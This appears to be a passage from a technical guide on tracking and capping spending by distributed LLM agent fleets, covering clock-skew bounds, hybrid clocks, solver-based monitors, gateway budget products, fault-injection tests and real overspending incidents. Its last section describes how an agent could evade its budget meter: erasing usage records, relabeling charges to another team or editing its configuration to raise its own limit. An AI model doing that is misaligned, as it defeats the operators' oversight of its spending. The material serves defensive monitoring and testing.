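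With one round per second, each site's peak in a two-second period is typically about 18 calls, so the highest possible total falls to about 1,800. This takes 200 messages per second. A burst can still cause a false alarm, and a slow site delays the next round, which widens the range of possible totals.

### What an agent can decide from the messages it has received

An investigator can wait for all the logs, but an agent may have to decide whether to open another call before they arrive. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a language for writing such decisions into an agent's program. A *guard* is a condition that determines which branch the program takes. It can use only events that are *causally visible* to the agent, meaning that they happened before the decision.

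The expression `@B.open` is the value of `open` at agent B's latest event visible to the deciding agent. Every message carries a vector clock, the sender's latest values for other agents, and the results of the conditions the guards use. The recipient copies an entry if the sender has more recent information. Agent A can therefore learn about B through C, without receiving a message from B.

Bollig's main example is a code review. One agent tests a change to a program, another checks its security, and a third decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the third agent receives this result. A later test then fails, but the third agent decides before it learns of the failure, so the guard allows the merge. A monitor with a complete log would block the merge, but the third agent doesn't have that information. If the policy is to wait until all the tests have finished, the agents need to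 exchange more messages before the decision.

Bollig proved that each agent evaluates its guards correctly for the events visible to it, and checked the proof with the program Lean. The language runs in a prototype of ZipperGen, a framework for coordinating agents, but Bollig has not yet evaluated it on realistic workflows.

Suppose A and B may have five open calls between them, and A wants to open three. Its guard could be

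`open + 3 + @B.open ≤ 5`.

As with mergeable counters whose lists travel with every message, the visible values always come from a consistent global state, so no guard counts a handed-over call at both agents. But B may have opened calls that A's values don't yet include. If each agent's latest values show no open calls at either agent, each guard allows three, and the total can reach six. The agents still need permits to enforce the limit.

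The wording also matters when A hasn't yet heard from B. In Causal Past Logic, any comparison that uses a missing value is false. The guard above then prevents A from opening its calls, which is safe. A programmer might instead write

`not (open + 3 + @B.open > 5)`.

This looks equivalent, but here the false comparison makes the whole guard true, and A opens its calls without any information about B.

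Guards are more reliable for stopping agents that have spent too much, because once the visible total exceeds the limit, it stays above it, as with mergeable counters. Such a guard may react late, and it won't work until the agent has received a value from every other agent in the sum. Even if 99 agents had spent $12,000, one missing value would make the comparison evaluate to false. Each agent should therefore send its starting value to all the others before any of them begins to spend.

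## Narrowing the answer with clock bounds and probabilities

When sites exchange few messages, the order of those messages rules out very few combinations of simultaneous states. Clocks can rule out most of the rest if we know the *skew bound* s, the largest possible difference between any two sites' clocks. Stoller's *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* (2000) put the usual synchronisation error at a few milliseconds on a local network and a few tens of milliseconds across the internet.

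### Lower and upper bounds on open calls

We define the reference time as the midpoint between the fastest and slowest clocks in the fleet. No clock is more than s/2 away from it, so an event with timestamp t happened at a reference time between t − s/2 and t + s/2. States at two sites could have coincided only if their recorded intervals overlap after we widen each by s/2 at both ends.

In the 12:00 handover, A's 30 open calls ended 100 milliseconds before B's 30 began. If the timestamps are accurate and s is 10 milliseconds, the widened intervals don't overlap, so we can reject the false total of 60 without looking at any messages. If s is 200 milliseconds, the intervals overlap, so we can't reject it this way.

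*Understanding the Timed Distributed Trace of a Partially Synchronous System at Runtime* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives each local state a definite interval, which is s/2 shorter than the recorded one at each end, and a possible interval, which is s/2 longer at each end. With s = 10 ms, a two-second call is definitely open for 1.99 seconds and possibly open for 2.01 seconds. With s = 1 s, it is definitely open for one second and possibly open for three. In that second case, if 750 calls start every second, an average of 750 are definitely open at any moment and 2,250 are possibly open, while the true average is 1,500.

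Counting each call separately is too cautious, because all calls at a site share one clock and any error shifts them together. A better procedure for reference time T uses the site's count:

1. In each site's log, find the lowest and highest number of open calls between timestamps T − s/2 and T + s/2.
2. Add up the lowest counts to get the lower bound for the fleet.
3. Add up the highest counts to get the upper bound.

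The table shows the average bounds for the steady fleet, assuming that calls start independently.

| Skew bound s | Counting each call separately | Using site counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,493 to 1,508 | 1,493 to 1,507 |
| 100 ms | 1,425 to 1,575 | 1,444 to 1,556 |
| 1 s | 750 to 2,250 | about 1,240 to 1,760 |

The fleet definitely exceeded its limit if the lower bound is above 2,000 at any time, and never exceeded it if the upper bound never passes 2,000. With s = 10 ms, the bounds are inconclusive only for true totals between about 1,990 and 2,010. With s = 1 s, that range grows to roughly 1,720 to 2,340.

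Even the wider bounds are much tighter than those from message order alone, which allowed a total of about 2,600 in a typical minute. They can also prove an excess that message order couldn't. For example, if 3,000 calls were open for several minutes, the lower bound with s = 1 s would be about 2,600.

### Hybrid logical clocks

Timestamps alone can put events in the wrong order, even when a message shows the right order. Suppose A's clock is 100 milliseconds fast and B's is 100 milliseconds slow during the 12:05 handover. A opens 20 calls at a true time of 12:05:00.100 but records 12:05:00.200. B closes 20 calls at a true time of 12:05:00.200 but records 12:05:00.100. By these timestamps, the total first fell from 40 to 20, but it actually rose to 60.

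Lamport's logical clock would get the order right, but *Session Guarantees with Raft and Hybrid Logical Clocks* (2018) points out that logical timestamps have no relation to the time of day. A *hybrid logical clock* combines the two in a pair of numbers, l and c. The first is the latest clock reading that the site knows of, including readings it received in messages. The second is a counter that orders events with the same l. Tekken Valapil, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, give the full rules:

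1. For a local event or a sent message, the site sets l to its previous l or its own clock reading, whichever is later. If l stays the same, it adds one to c. Otherwise, it resets c to zero.
2. For a received message, the site sets l to the latest of its previous l, the message's l and its own clock reading. If its own reading is later than both of the others, it resets c to zero. Otherwise, it sets c to one more than the highest c that came with the chosen l.

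The table applies these rules to the handover. Each change of 20 calls is treated as one event, and times are given as fractions of a second after 12:05:00.

| Event | Site's own clock | l | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A opens 20 calls | .200 | .200 | 0 |
| A sends the message | .200 | .200 | 1 |
| B receives the message | .090 | .200 | 2 |
| B closes 20 calls | .100 | .200 | 3 |

A's event now comes first, and the total between the two events is correctly 60. B's l stays at .200 until B's own clock catches up, so l is never more than s ahead of that clock. *Achieving Causality with Physical Clocks* (2021) gives a theoretical limit on c that grows with the number of processes and the skew, but according to *GentleRain+* (2016), c stays very small in practice.

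If a monitor reads every site's state at the same hybrid timestamp, it always gets a consistent global state. Each message carries two numbers instead of the 100 in a vector clock. However, as with Lamport's clock, an earlier timestamp doesn't prove that one event happened before another, so the monitor can't determine which other combinations of states were possible.

*Hybrid vector clocks* keep more of this information. *Using Weaker Consistency Models with Monitoring and Recovery for Improving Performance* (Nguyen, Charapko and colleagues, 2019) describes each one as a list of the latest clock readings a site has from every other site. The site can replace any reading more than s old with its own time minus s, and each such entry needs only one bit. In the paper's example with ten processes, three numbers and ten bits replace ten numbers. Sites that seldom communicate would save the most.

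### Searching the possible histories

Stoller's method uses only clocks. Tracking message order by adding vector clocks to messages means changing every communicating part of a program, which is impossible when some of the source code is unavailable. Message order can also miss coordination that relies on time passing. For example, when an expired permit passes to another site, no message connects the first site's last call to the second site's first. Message order therefore can't rule out an overlap between the two calls, but clocks can.

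In this method, one event definitely occurred before another at a different site if its latest possible time is earlier than the other's earliest possible time. Stoller uses this order to test whether a condition possibly or definitely held. A third test checks for a single global state that meets the condition and whose local states all definitely overlapped, which means the system certainly passed through it.

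The first two tests take time proportional to the length of the logs if the clock error is small compared with the time between changes. If changes at each site are always more than s apart, each local state can coincide with at most three states at any other site. But the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of sites. One minute of the example fleet's logs could allow about 10^50 combinations, far fewer than the 10^295 that message order allowed but still too many to search.

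The third test is fast for any condition, taking O(EN log N) time for N processes with up to E events each, but it would almost never find a state in the example fleet. With 1,500 changes a second and s = 10 ms, all 100 sites would have to stay unchanged for 10 milliseconds, which happens at about three in ten million moments. The lower bound on open calls is more useful because it doesn't require the exact state of every site.

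### Giving the problem to a solver

An *SMT solver* is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic formulas. Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers*, used one called Z3 to combine clocks and messages. For open calls, the solver would have to choose a hybrid timestamp and a count for every site that meet these requirements:

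- **Clocks:** The l values of any two sites differ by at most s.
- **Counts:** Each site's count matches its log at the chosen timestamp.
- **Messages:** If the chosen state of one site includes the receipt of a message, the chosen state of the sender includes its sending.
- **Limit:** The counts add up to more than 2,000.

If the solver finds a solution, the fleet may have exceeded its limit, and the solution shows one way it could have done so. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the fleet did not exceed its limit.

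In the researchers' example, one process uses a shared resource from time 45 to 50, and a second process uses it from 55 to 60. The solver finds a possible overlap if the clocks can differ by more than five units. If the first process sends a message at 51 that the second receives at 54, no overlap is possible, however much the clocks differ.

The tests used one-second runs of ten simulated processes, mostly with s = 10 ms. Some conditions involved sums, such as at least five of ten variables being 1 at once. Solving took less time when processes sent fewer messages or changed their variables less often. Raising the message delay from 0.1 to 100 milliseconds added at most half a second. For some conditions, solving time rose and then fell as the skew bound grew. If one second of logs takes three seconds to solve, the monitor needs three machines to keep up.

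The two-layered monitor from 2020 reduces this work by running a quick test first. When a variable changes, the test treats the old value as still possible for another s. To check whether a sum exceeded a limit, it adds up each process's highest possible value, as in the upper bound on open calls. The test catches every possible excess but can raise false alarms because it ignores messages. The solver then checks only the periods that the test flags.

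The solver alone took 81 seconds to check ten processes that took turns using a resource and occasionally released it at the wrong time. When the quick test ran first, it took two seconds and the solver then needed 1.1 seconds, with the same results. Across all settings, the two-layered monitor reduced monitoring overhead by at least 85%, and by 90% on average.

Detecting an arbitrary condition is still NP-complete with synchronised clocks, because every process may change its state within a single period of length s. Checking a sum against a limit is again an exception. Marzullo and Neiger showed that a monitor can treat events more than s apart as if a message connected them. An investigator can add these connections to the minimum-cut network to find the highest total that both clocks and messages allow. For the example fleet, it makes sense to calculate the simple upper bound first and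 use the minimum cut only for the periods when that bound exceeds 2,000.

### When the assumed bound is wrong

If the assumed skew bound is too large, the monitor considers states that couldn't have coincided. If it is too small, the monitor overlooks some that could. Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems*, calculated the effect for conditions that must hold at all n processes at once. If the condition becomes true at each process for a single time unit with probability β per unit, let

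f(x) = (1 − (1 − β)^x)^(n−1).

A case counts as real if the true bound s allows it, even if it never occurred. If the monitor uses an assumed bound s′, the share of its alarms that are correct is f(min(s, s′))/f(s′), and the share of real cases it finds is f(min(s, s′))/f(s).

With 20 processes, β = 1% and a true bound of 200 time units, a monitor set to a bound of 300 finds every case, but 83% of its alarms are false. A monitor set to 100 raises no false alarms but finds only about 0.3% of the cases. If a monitor doesn't use clocks at all, about 93% of its alarms would be false, and simulations agreed with this figure.

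Tekken Valapil and colleagues measured the effect on their quick test, which also raises false alarms because it ignores messages. The table shows results for ten processes in two settings, one that produced 2,907 real cases and another that produced 71.

| Assumed bound, as a share of the true one | Found, of 2,907 | Correct alarms | Found, of 71 | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 29% | 100% | 1.3% |
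| 50% | 96% | 38% | 62% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 93% | 0% | No alarms |

These error rates apply to conditions that must hold at every process, and the rates for a limit on a sum may be quite different. For open calls, assuming too small a clock bound can produce a false proof in either direction, while assuming too large a bound only widens the range of undecided totals. An organisation should therefore choose a generous bound or have each site record its current clock error with every event, since Stoller's method allows the error to vary.

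### Estimating how likely an excess was

"Possibly exceeded" could mean a chance of 1% or 99%. *Predicate Detection in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Zhu, Cao and Raynal, 2013) replaces it with a probability. The method assigns a probability to each step from one consistent global state to the next, multiplies these along every possible path, and adds up the results for the paths on which the condition holds. The step probabilities can come from past data. Without such data, all possible next steps are given equal probability.

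In the earlier example, instances A and B each open three calls and later close them, with no messages between them. After one instance opens its calls, the next step is equally likely to be that instance closing them or the other opening its own. The total therefore reaches six with probability one half, rather than the two thirds that equally likely orderings would give.

Neither figure accounts for how long the calls lasted. If each instance held its calls for two seconds at a random time within the same hour, the chance of an overlap would be only about 0.1%. The result is therefore only as accurate as the assumed step probabilities.

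Zhu and colleagues tested their method by simulating traffic at two neighbouring intersections and counting how often the total number of vehicles exceeded 75. With an average message delay of one minute, counting only definite cases gave a total about 38% off the true number. Counting every case with a probability of at least 90% came close to the true number, but lower thresholds produced false detections. They left the choice of threshold to future work. Their method may have to examine every consistent state, which is impractical for 100 sites without frequent messages.

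If the sites' clock errors are independent, a simpler way to estimate the example fleet's total is to add up the sites' counts at the same recorded time. If s is one second and the errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, this sum is usually within about 40 of the true total, because some errors cancel. The guaranteed bounds are about 260 away on each side. The sum is less reliable during a burst, when the counts at many sites change in the same direction at once.

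### Charges near midnight

Clock differences can also assign a charge to the wrong day. Suppose the coordinator's clock defines the day and differs from every site's clock by at most s. The charges assigned to the wrong day at each midnight then total at most what the fleet spends in a period of length s. If s is 1 second, that is about 12 cents at the permitted pace and $50 in a burst of $50 a second. If s is 10 milliseconds, it is about a tenth of a cent and 50 cents.

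The same amounts can be counted in the wrong hour, where they matter more because the hourly limit is smaller. An error of $50 is 0.5% of the daily limit but 5% of an hourly limit of $1,000.

Whether a report dates charges by when requests start or when they finish can matter far more than clock error. If every instance has a typical request in progress at midnight, $345 of charges start on one day and end on the next, so a report that uses start times and one that uses finish times will differ by that amount even with perfect clocks.

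Each attempt should therefore have one recorded timestamp that determines its day and hour. The reservation time is the best choice, because the site has to take the money from that day's lease. The settlement, any correction and the provider's bill should use this timestamp, however late they arrive. Every charge then belongs to exactly one hour and one day, so the hourly totals add up to the daily total and the daily totals to the monthly one. A wrong clock can move a charge to a neighbouring day, but it can't make the charge disappear or count twice.

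Without this rule, the site and the coordinator might date charges by their own clocks. Suppose the site dates a $50 charge to Monday and the coordinator dates it to Tuesday. If Monday's total comes from the coordinator and Tuesday's from the site, neither total includes the charge. If the sources are swapped, both totals include it.

A hybrid logical clock is a good source for the timestamp because it never runs backwards. With an ordinary clock, if a site corrects a fast clock just after midnight, the time may return to the previous day, and new charges could go into a total that had already closed. The hybrid clock also keeps related charges in order. If an agent makes a charge on Tuesday and then sends a message that starts a sub-agent at another site, the sub-agent's charges can't be dated Monday, even if that site's clock is slow.

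## How far deployed monitors lag, and how to test one

Clock errors misplace only a few seconds of spending. The delay between passing a limit and stopping the agents can be minutes or hours, so it usually accounts for most of the overshoot. If a monitor counts each charge when the call ends, the worst-case overshoot is

R × (I + D + H) + F,

where R is the spending rate, I the reporting interval, D the message delay, H the time it takes to stop the agents from starting new calls, and F the cost of the calls still in flight at that point.

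In the worst case, the total passes the limit just after a site has reported. The report showing this reaches the coordinator I + D seconds later, the agents keep starting calls for another H seconds, and the provider still charges for the calls running at that point. At a steady rate, F is R times the average length of a call.

In 2026, an accounting agent got into a loop, made more than 15,000 API calls in less than an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). Mandiant, a security company that is part of Google Cloud, published the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Nobody had attacked the agent. Churchill explains in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) that the agent found an empty value in a ledger, the tool it used to format the record failed, and it kept trying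 to correct the problem.

The agent spent at least $14 a second on average, making about four calls a second at $3.33 each. If a monitor had received reports every ten seconds, with two seconds of message delay and five seconds to stop the agent, the agent could have overspent by about $240 in those 17 seconds. If each call had lasted ten seconds, the calls still running when the agent stopped would have added about $140.

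The table leaves out calls in flight and assumes that spending continues at the same rate until the monitor stops it.

| Time until the agents stop | Accounting agent, $14 a second | Example fleet at its permitted pace | Example fleet in a burst of $50 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | $240 | $2 | $850 |
| 10 minutes | $8,300 | $69 | $30,000 |
| 2 hours | $100,000 | $830 | $360,000 |
| 8 hours | $400,000 | $3,300 | $1.4 million |
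| 24 hours | $1.2 million | $10,000 | $4.3 million |

With a 17-second loop, the example fleet's burst would overshoot the alarm threshold by $850, plus about $345 for calls in flight. The alarm would have to sound at about $8,800 to keep the total below $10,000.

R should be the highest rate the agents can reach, because an average from normal operation may be far too low. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* quotes an example from OWASP, a security non-profit, in which the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by the hundredth turn as an agent's context grows. No single request looks excessive, but many such sessions cost hundreds of dollars.

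For open calls, R is the rate at which their number grows, and F is zero. If the number grew by 100 a second, a 17-second loop would let it pass the limit by 1,700 calls. An alarm can't protect the shared tool from a burst like that, so the tool needs permits.

### Budgets that relied on late billing data

In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent set up five large servers and then repeated the setup several times, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

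AWS's budget alerts use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. The agent's spending averaged about eight cents a second, so a monitor with a ten-minute delay would have kept the overshoot to roughly $45. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. AWS charged the agency $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude.

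AWS records the start of a server or a model call within minutes, long before the cost appears in its billing data. A monitor can therefore estimate spending from these events and a price list. An organisation can also block expensive server types in the agent's account, so a faulty agent can't start them.

In 2026, an attacker ran up a bill of A$25,672.86 overnight on the Google Cloud account of Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant with a budget of A$10. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Davies saw the budget alert only after Google had charged A$10,000. Google charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to customer support. The account also had a spending cap, but Google automatically raised it at least tenfold during the attack. Google appears to have waived the charge. A limit that rises automatically with spending gives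 little protection, so operators should check who or what can change it.

Cloud providers now offer caps that pause a service instead of only sending an alert. AWS announced one in September 2026, at first for a limited number of customers, according to Heaton's *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (2026). Google had introduced caps in March for projects that use its Gemini models. These take effect after about ten minutes, and the customer pays for the excess, according to Mynavi News' *Google、Gemini APIにプロジェクト単位の支出上限機能 「予算超過リスク」抑制へ* (2026). In November, Google made caps generally available for four services, including the Gemini API, but customers still pay for usage during any enforcement delay, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

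Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case in which someone used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. At that rate, about $35 a second, a ten-minute monitoring delay would cost about $21,000.

Slow spending can also become expensive if nobody notices it. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker used a stolen key from METR, an AI research organisation, for about three weeks and consumed roughly $600,000 of model credits. That is only about 33 cents a second, or $29,000 a day, so even a daily check of spending against a $10,000 limit would probably have revealed it.

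### How six products enforce their limits

Many organisations will use a limit built into a gateway or agent platform. Cloudflare (2026) added spending limits to its AI Gateway in June. Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes another gateway with limits for individual agents, and Microsoft offers token limits in its Azure API Management gateway.

Docker Agent, described in Docker's *Budget*, and Microsoft's open-source TokenOps instead track a whole run, including its sub-agents. Snowflake's data platform checks an agent's accumulated usage from time to time, according to *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*.

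| Product | Location of the total | Time of the check | Possible delay | Shared with sub-agents? | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Gateway | Before a request, using the cost of earlier ones | "Real time", but no figure | Probably, if their requests carry the same label | Blocks requests or sends them to another model |
| Redpanda | Gateway, with one total per agent name | Before a request, using the cost of earlier ones | No figure | No information; agents with different names have separate totals | Rejects requests until the next period |
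| Azure API Management | Each gateway separately, in tokens | Before a request; final usage follows afterwards | No figure | Yes, if they use the same key | Rejects requests |
| Docker Agent | Memory of the running program | Between turns | The turn in progress | Yes | Ends the run |
| TokenOps | Shared ledger, with local copies by default | Before a call | No figure for local copies; strict mode reads the ledger each time | Yes, even in separate processes | Halts the run until an operator resumes it |
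| Snowflake | Usage records for the agent | Periodically, after the spending | Up to eight hours, or two with a faster option | No information | Runs a procedure that the customer wrote, for example to revoke access |

The same limit can allow very different total spending in these products. Redpanda's default budget applies to each agent separately. If the example fleet's 5,000 instances ran under different names, a default of $10,000 a day would let them spend $50 million a day in total. A default of $2 would keep the total within $10,000, but busy agents couldn't use what idle agents left unspent. Azure's gateways also count separately, so a token quota worth $10,000 at each of ten gateways would allow $100,000 in total.

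Microsoft warns that concurrent requests can briefly exceed Azure's limits, because the gateway receives the final token count only after the response. Cloudflare and Redpanda don't say whether they reserve money before a call. Without a reservation, many requests can pass the budget check at the same time.

When a budget runs out, Redpanda returns an error in the provider's usual rate-limit format. Existing client libraries can handle this error, but they may keep retrying even if the budget doesn't reset until midnight. Azure uses different error codes for short-term rate limits and exhausted quotas, so an agent can more easily tell when retrying is pointless. Cloudflare offers the option of switching to a cheaper model, which keeps the agents working but lets spending continue past the limit.

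Docker Agent's budget covers one session. Its counters reset to zero if the program restarts, even when the agent resumes a saved conversation. An agent with a $5 budget that crashed and restarted ten times could spend more than $50. A model without a known price adds nothing to the dollar total, although Docker displays a warning. Operators can avoid this gap by entering a price or adding a token limit.

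Snowflake's budget can miss some of an agent's usage. The cost of a request that starts in Snowflake CoWork, another of the company's products, counts towards CoWork even when the request calls the agent. Revoking access at the limit also won't stop a user who can reach the agent through a second role. Snowflake doesn't say whether revoking access interrupts a request that is already running.

TokenOps comes closest to the reservation method, because one of its rules checks whether the next call's maximum cost fits the remaining budget. But by default it reads a local copy of the total, and Microsoft gives no limit on how far that copy can fall behind when several processes spend at once. In Microsoft's test, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014 and the number of runs that finished within their cap rose from 18 to 26 out of 27, though so few runs give little evidence about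 rare failures.

### Injecting known spending and faults

An early version of TokenOps had a bug that Microsoft's tests missed. Two agents in separate processes shared a $2 budget, but each process kept its own count, so together they could spend $4 while every local check passed. To catch this, a tester has to compare the fleet's actual spending with the limit, using a record that doesn't come from the monitor.

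For the example fleet, the tester can set a $10 limit and run a script at each of the 100 sites. If each script makes 100 calls at a tenth of a cent each, the fleet spends exactly $10. A simulated provider that returns fixed usage reports is enough for most tests. The last run should use the real provider through a separate account, so that the bill covers only that run.

The first run has no faults. The final total should be $10.00, and an alarm with a 5% tolerance should sound after the total passes $9.50 and before it passes $10. The tester should also measure the terms in the overshoot formula:

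1. Make a charge of an unusual size at one site and record how long it takes to appear in the total. Repeat this at different points in the reporting cycle. The longest delay is an estimate of I + D.
2. Trigger the alarm and record the time until the last agent starts a call. This gives H.
3. Record the cost of the calls that are still running at that moment. This gives F.

The tester can record all the times on one clock, so clock differences between the sites don't affect the results. The delays matter more than the dollar amounts, because spending is much slower in a $10 test than in a real burst.

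The following runs each add a fault. Except in the test of simultaneous demand, the limit should be high enough that it doesn't interfere.

| Fault | Result with a correct monitor | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| All sites together request $50 of calls at once, with a $10 limit | A hard limit allows at most $10; an alarm stops the agents within the calculated overshoot | Spending stops at a multiple of the limit, such as $20 with two separate counters |
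| One site's reports arrive ten minutes late and in the wrong order | The total is temporarily too low, then catches up without falling | An old report replaces a newer one, and the total falls |
| 1,000 records arrive twice, and 500 calls need a second paid attempt | The total is $10.50 | The total is $11.50 because duplicates count, or $10.00 because retries don't |
| A site crashes with 15 calls open | The calls stay in the count until they expire; their reserved money stays unavailable | Phantom calls remain after the expiry time, or the money becomes available at once |
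| The crashed site restarts | Its spending continues from the saved count | Its count returns to zero, or it receives a new budget |
| A region with 30 sites loses its connection for ten minutes | The monitor marks the region's figures as old and later adds the missing spending once | The region's spending appears as zero, or the total counts it twice after reconnection |
| One site's clock jumps five minutes ahead just before midnight | Some charges move to the next day, but the sum for both days stays the same | Charges disappear or appear on both days, or two calls use one permit |

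The simultaneous test can reveal separate counters only if total demand is high enough. If the sites request only $10 in total, even 100 separate counters will give the right answer.

In the crash test, the tester should compare the monitor's count with the shared tool's own list of running requests. A count that drops immediately may look correct on the dashboard while the tool is still processing all 15 requests. The monitor should also show when it last received data from the site.

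To cut off a region, the tester should block its network connection to the coordinator but leave its agents and their connection to the provider running, so that the region can still spend during the fault. If its sites hold leases, they should spend the leased money and then stop. After ten minutes, the tester restores the connection and has every site send its reports twice, because lost confirmations often cause many repeated messages after an outage.

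The clock test also violates any assumed bound on clock skew of less than five minutes. A monitor that uses this bound to decide whether the fleet definitely exceeded its call limit should detect the bad clock and report no result. If the test produces two calls on one permit, that suggests permits expire at a time of day rather than after a duration.

Testing how an agent reacts when the monitor refuses a call requires running an agent, because scripts only show whether the monitor adds correctly. SC Media describes such a test by the security company Forcepoint, in which a research agent received search results that always suggested more topics. Without protection, the agent made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10 and stopped only because it reached the test's maximum. With a limit on calls, a limit on nested searches and an automatic stop, it made one call and spent $0.02. Microsoft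 tested TokenOps in a similar way, using search results with missing text and hidden prices so that the agent could never finish its research.

### Comparing the records with the bill

After the run with the real provider, the tester compares the monitor's records with the bill. Lost records and duplicates can cancel out, so equal totals don't show that the records are correct. If the provider reports each request separately, the tester should match the attempts one by one.

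An attempt that appears only on the bill may have bypassed the gateway, or its record may have been lost. An attempt that appears only in the monitor may be a duplicate or a failed request that the provider didn't charge for. If both list the attempt but at different prices, the monitor may have an old price list or may be counting cached or hidden tokens incorrectly.

Some differences are by design. When a user's subscription covers a call, Redpanda records a cost of zero. It also leaves out charges for safety checks that run on Amazon Bedrock, which AWS bills directly. Microsoft describes the costs shown in its Foundry agent platform as estimates and recommends using the invoice for final accounts. The tester needs to list such exceptions in advance so they don't hide real errors.

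The comparison has to wait until the provider's data is complete, which can take a day on AWS. Credits and discounts may change the amounts again on the final invoice.

This comparison is worth repeating every day once the agents are in use, because it can show that a meter has stopped working, though it can't prevent an overrun. For the example fleet, an unexplained 1% difference on a full day's spending would be $100. Smaller differences can matter too. Help Net Security reports that one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. Such requests would hardly change the total, but they would appear on a detailed bill without a matching record at any site.

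### Stopping or continuing when the monitor is unreachable

A site that can't reach the monitor can *fail open*, letting its agents continue without a check, or *fail closed*, blocking them from starting new calls. Redpanda's gateway fails open when it can't read the budget or the current spending. TokenOps can fail closed in its strict mode. Cloudflare's announcement and Microsoft's description of the Azure limits don't cover this case.

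Failing open is cheap when agents behave normally. If the example fleet lost its monitor for 30 minutes, it would spend about $208 at its permitted rate. Stopping 5,000 instances for half an hour could easily cost more in lost work, and Microsoft warns that halting a legitimate run can cause an outage.

During a burst of $50 a second, however, the same 30 minutes would cost $90,000. The two problems may also occur together. A runaway group of agents can send enough requests to overload the monitor, and a system that fails open would then remove the limit just when it was needed.

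Each site could have a fixed allowance for outages, so that it neither stops at once nor spends without limit. It could spend another $5, then refuse new calls until the connection returns. The fleet could spend at most $500 during the outage, however long it lasted, if every call reserves its maximum cost. Like a $5 lease, the allowance would last more than an hour at the permitted pace but only seconds in a burst. If the limit must hold exactly, the allowances have to be deducted from the $10,000 in advance.

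Each site should save its allowance to disk, or it will receive the allowance again if it restarts during the outage. Calls that have already started should usually be allowed to finish, because the provider may charge for them even if the agent abandons them.

The shared tool needs a stricter rule, because even one extra call per site could make it fail for everyone. Sites should keep opening calls only until their current permits expire.

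### Keeping the meter out of the agent's reach

All of these tests assume that the reports come from a meter independent of the agent. TokenOps uses fixed rules rather than a model to decide when to stop, because Microsoft didn't want the agent being controlled to make that decision. The same reasoning applies to counting resource use. An agent that reports its own spending may stop reporting when it crashes, and one that is trying to finish a task may treat the budget as another error to fix.

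According to Churchill, the accounting agent had permission to read and change internal billing databases. Nobody reported that it altered its own usage records, but an agent with the same access to a usage log could erase the evidence of its spending, even without bad intentions.

Some of the products have similar weaknesses. Cloudflare's basic limits trust whatever user or team label the application sends, so an agent that controls the label could charge its calls to another team. In a closed beta, Cloudflare's gateway instead takes the identity from a verified login or service token. Operators raise Docker Agent's limit by editing a configuration file, so a coding agent that could edit that file and restart the program could give itself a larger budget.

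The meter should therefore run under a separate account, usually at the gateway. The agent shouldn't have the provider's key, write access to the usage log or permission to change limits. An organisation can test this by giving a tester access to an agent's sandbox. The tester then tries to call the provider directly, change a label, delete a record and restart the counter. Every attempt should either fail or leave the spending in the correct total.

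Attackers can also target the gateway. Help Net Security reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway for AI models. A compromised gateway could report false totals without help from an agent, so the daily comparison should use billing data that the gateway can't change.
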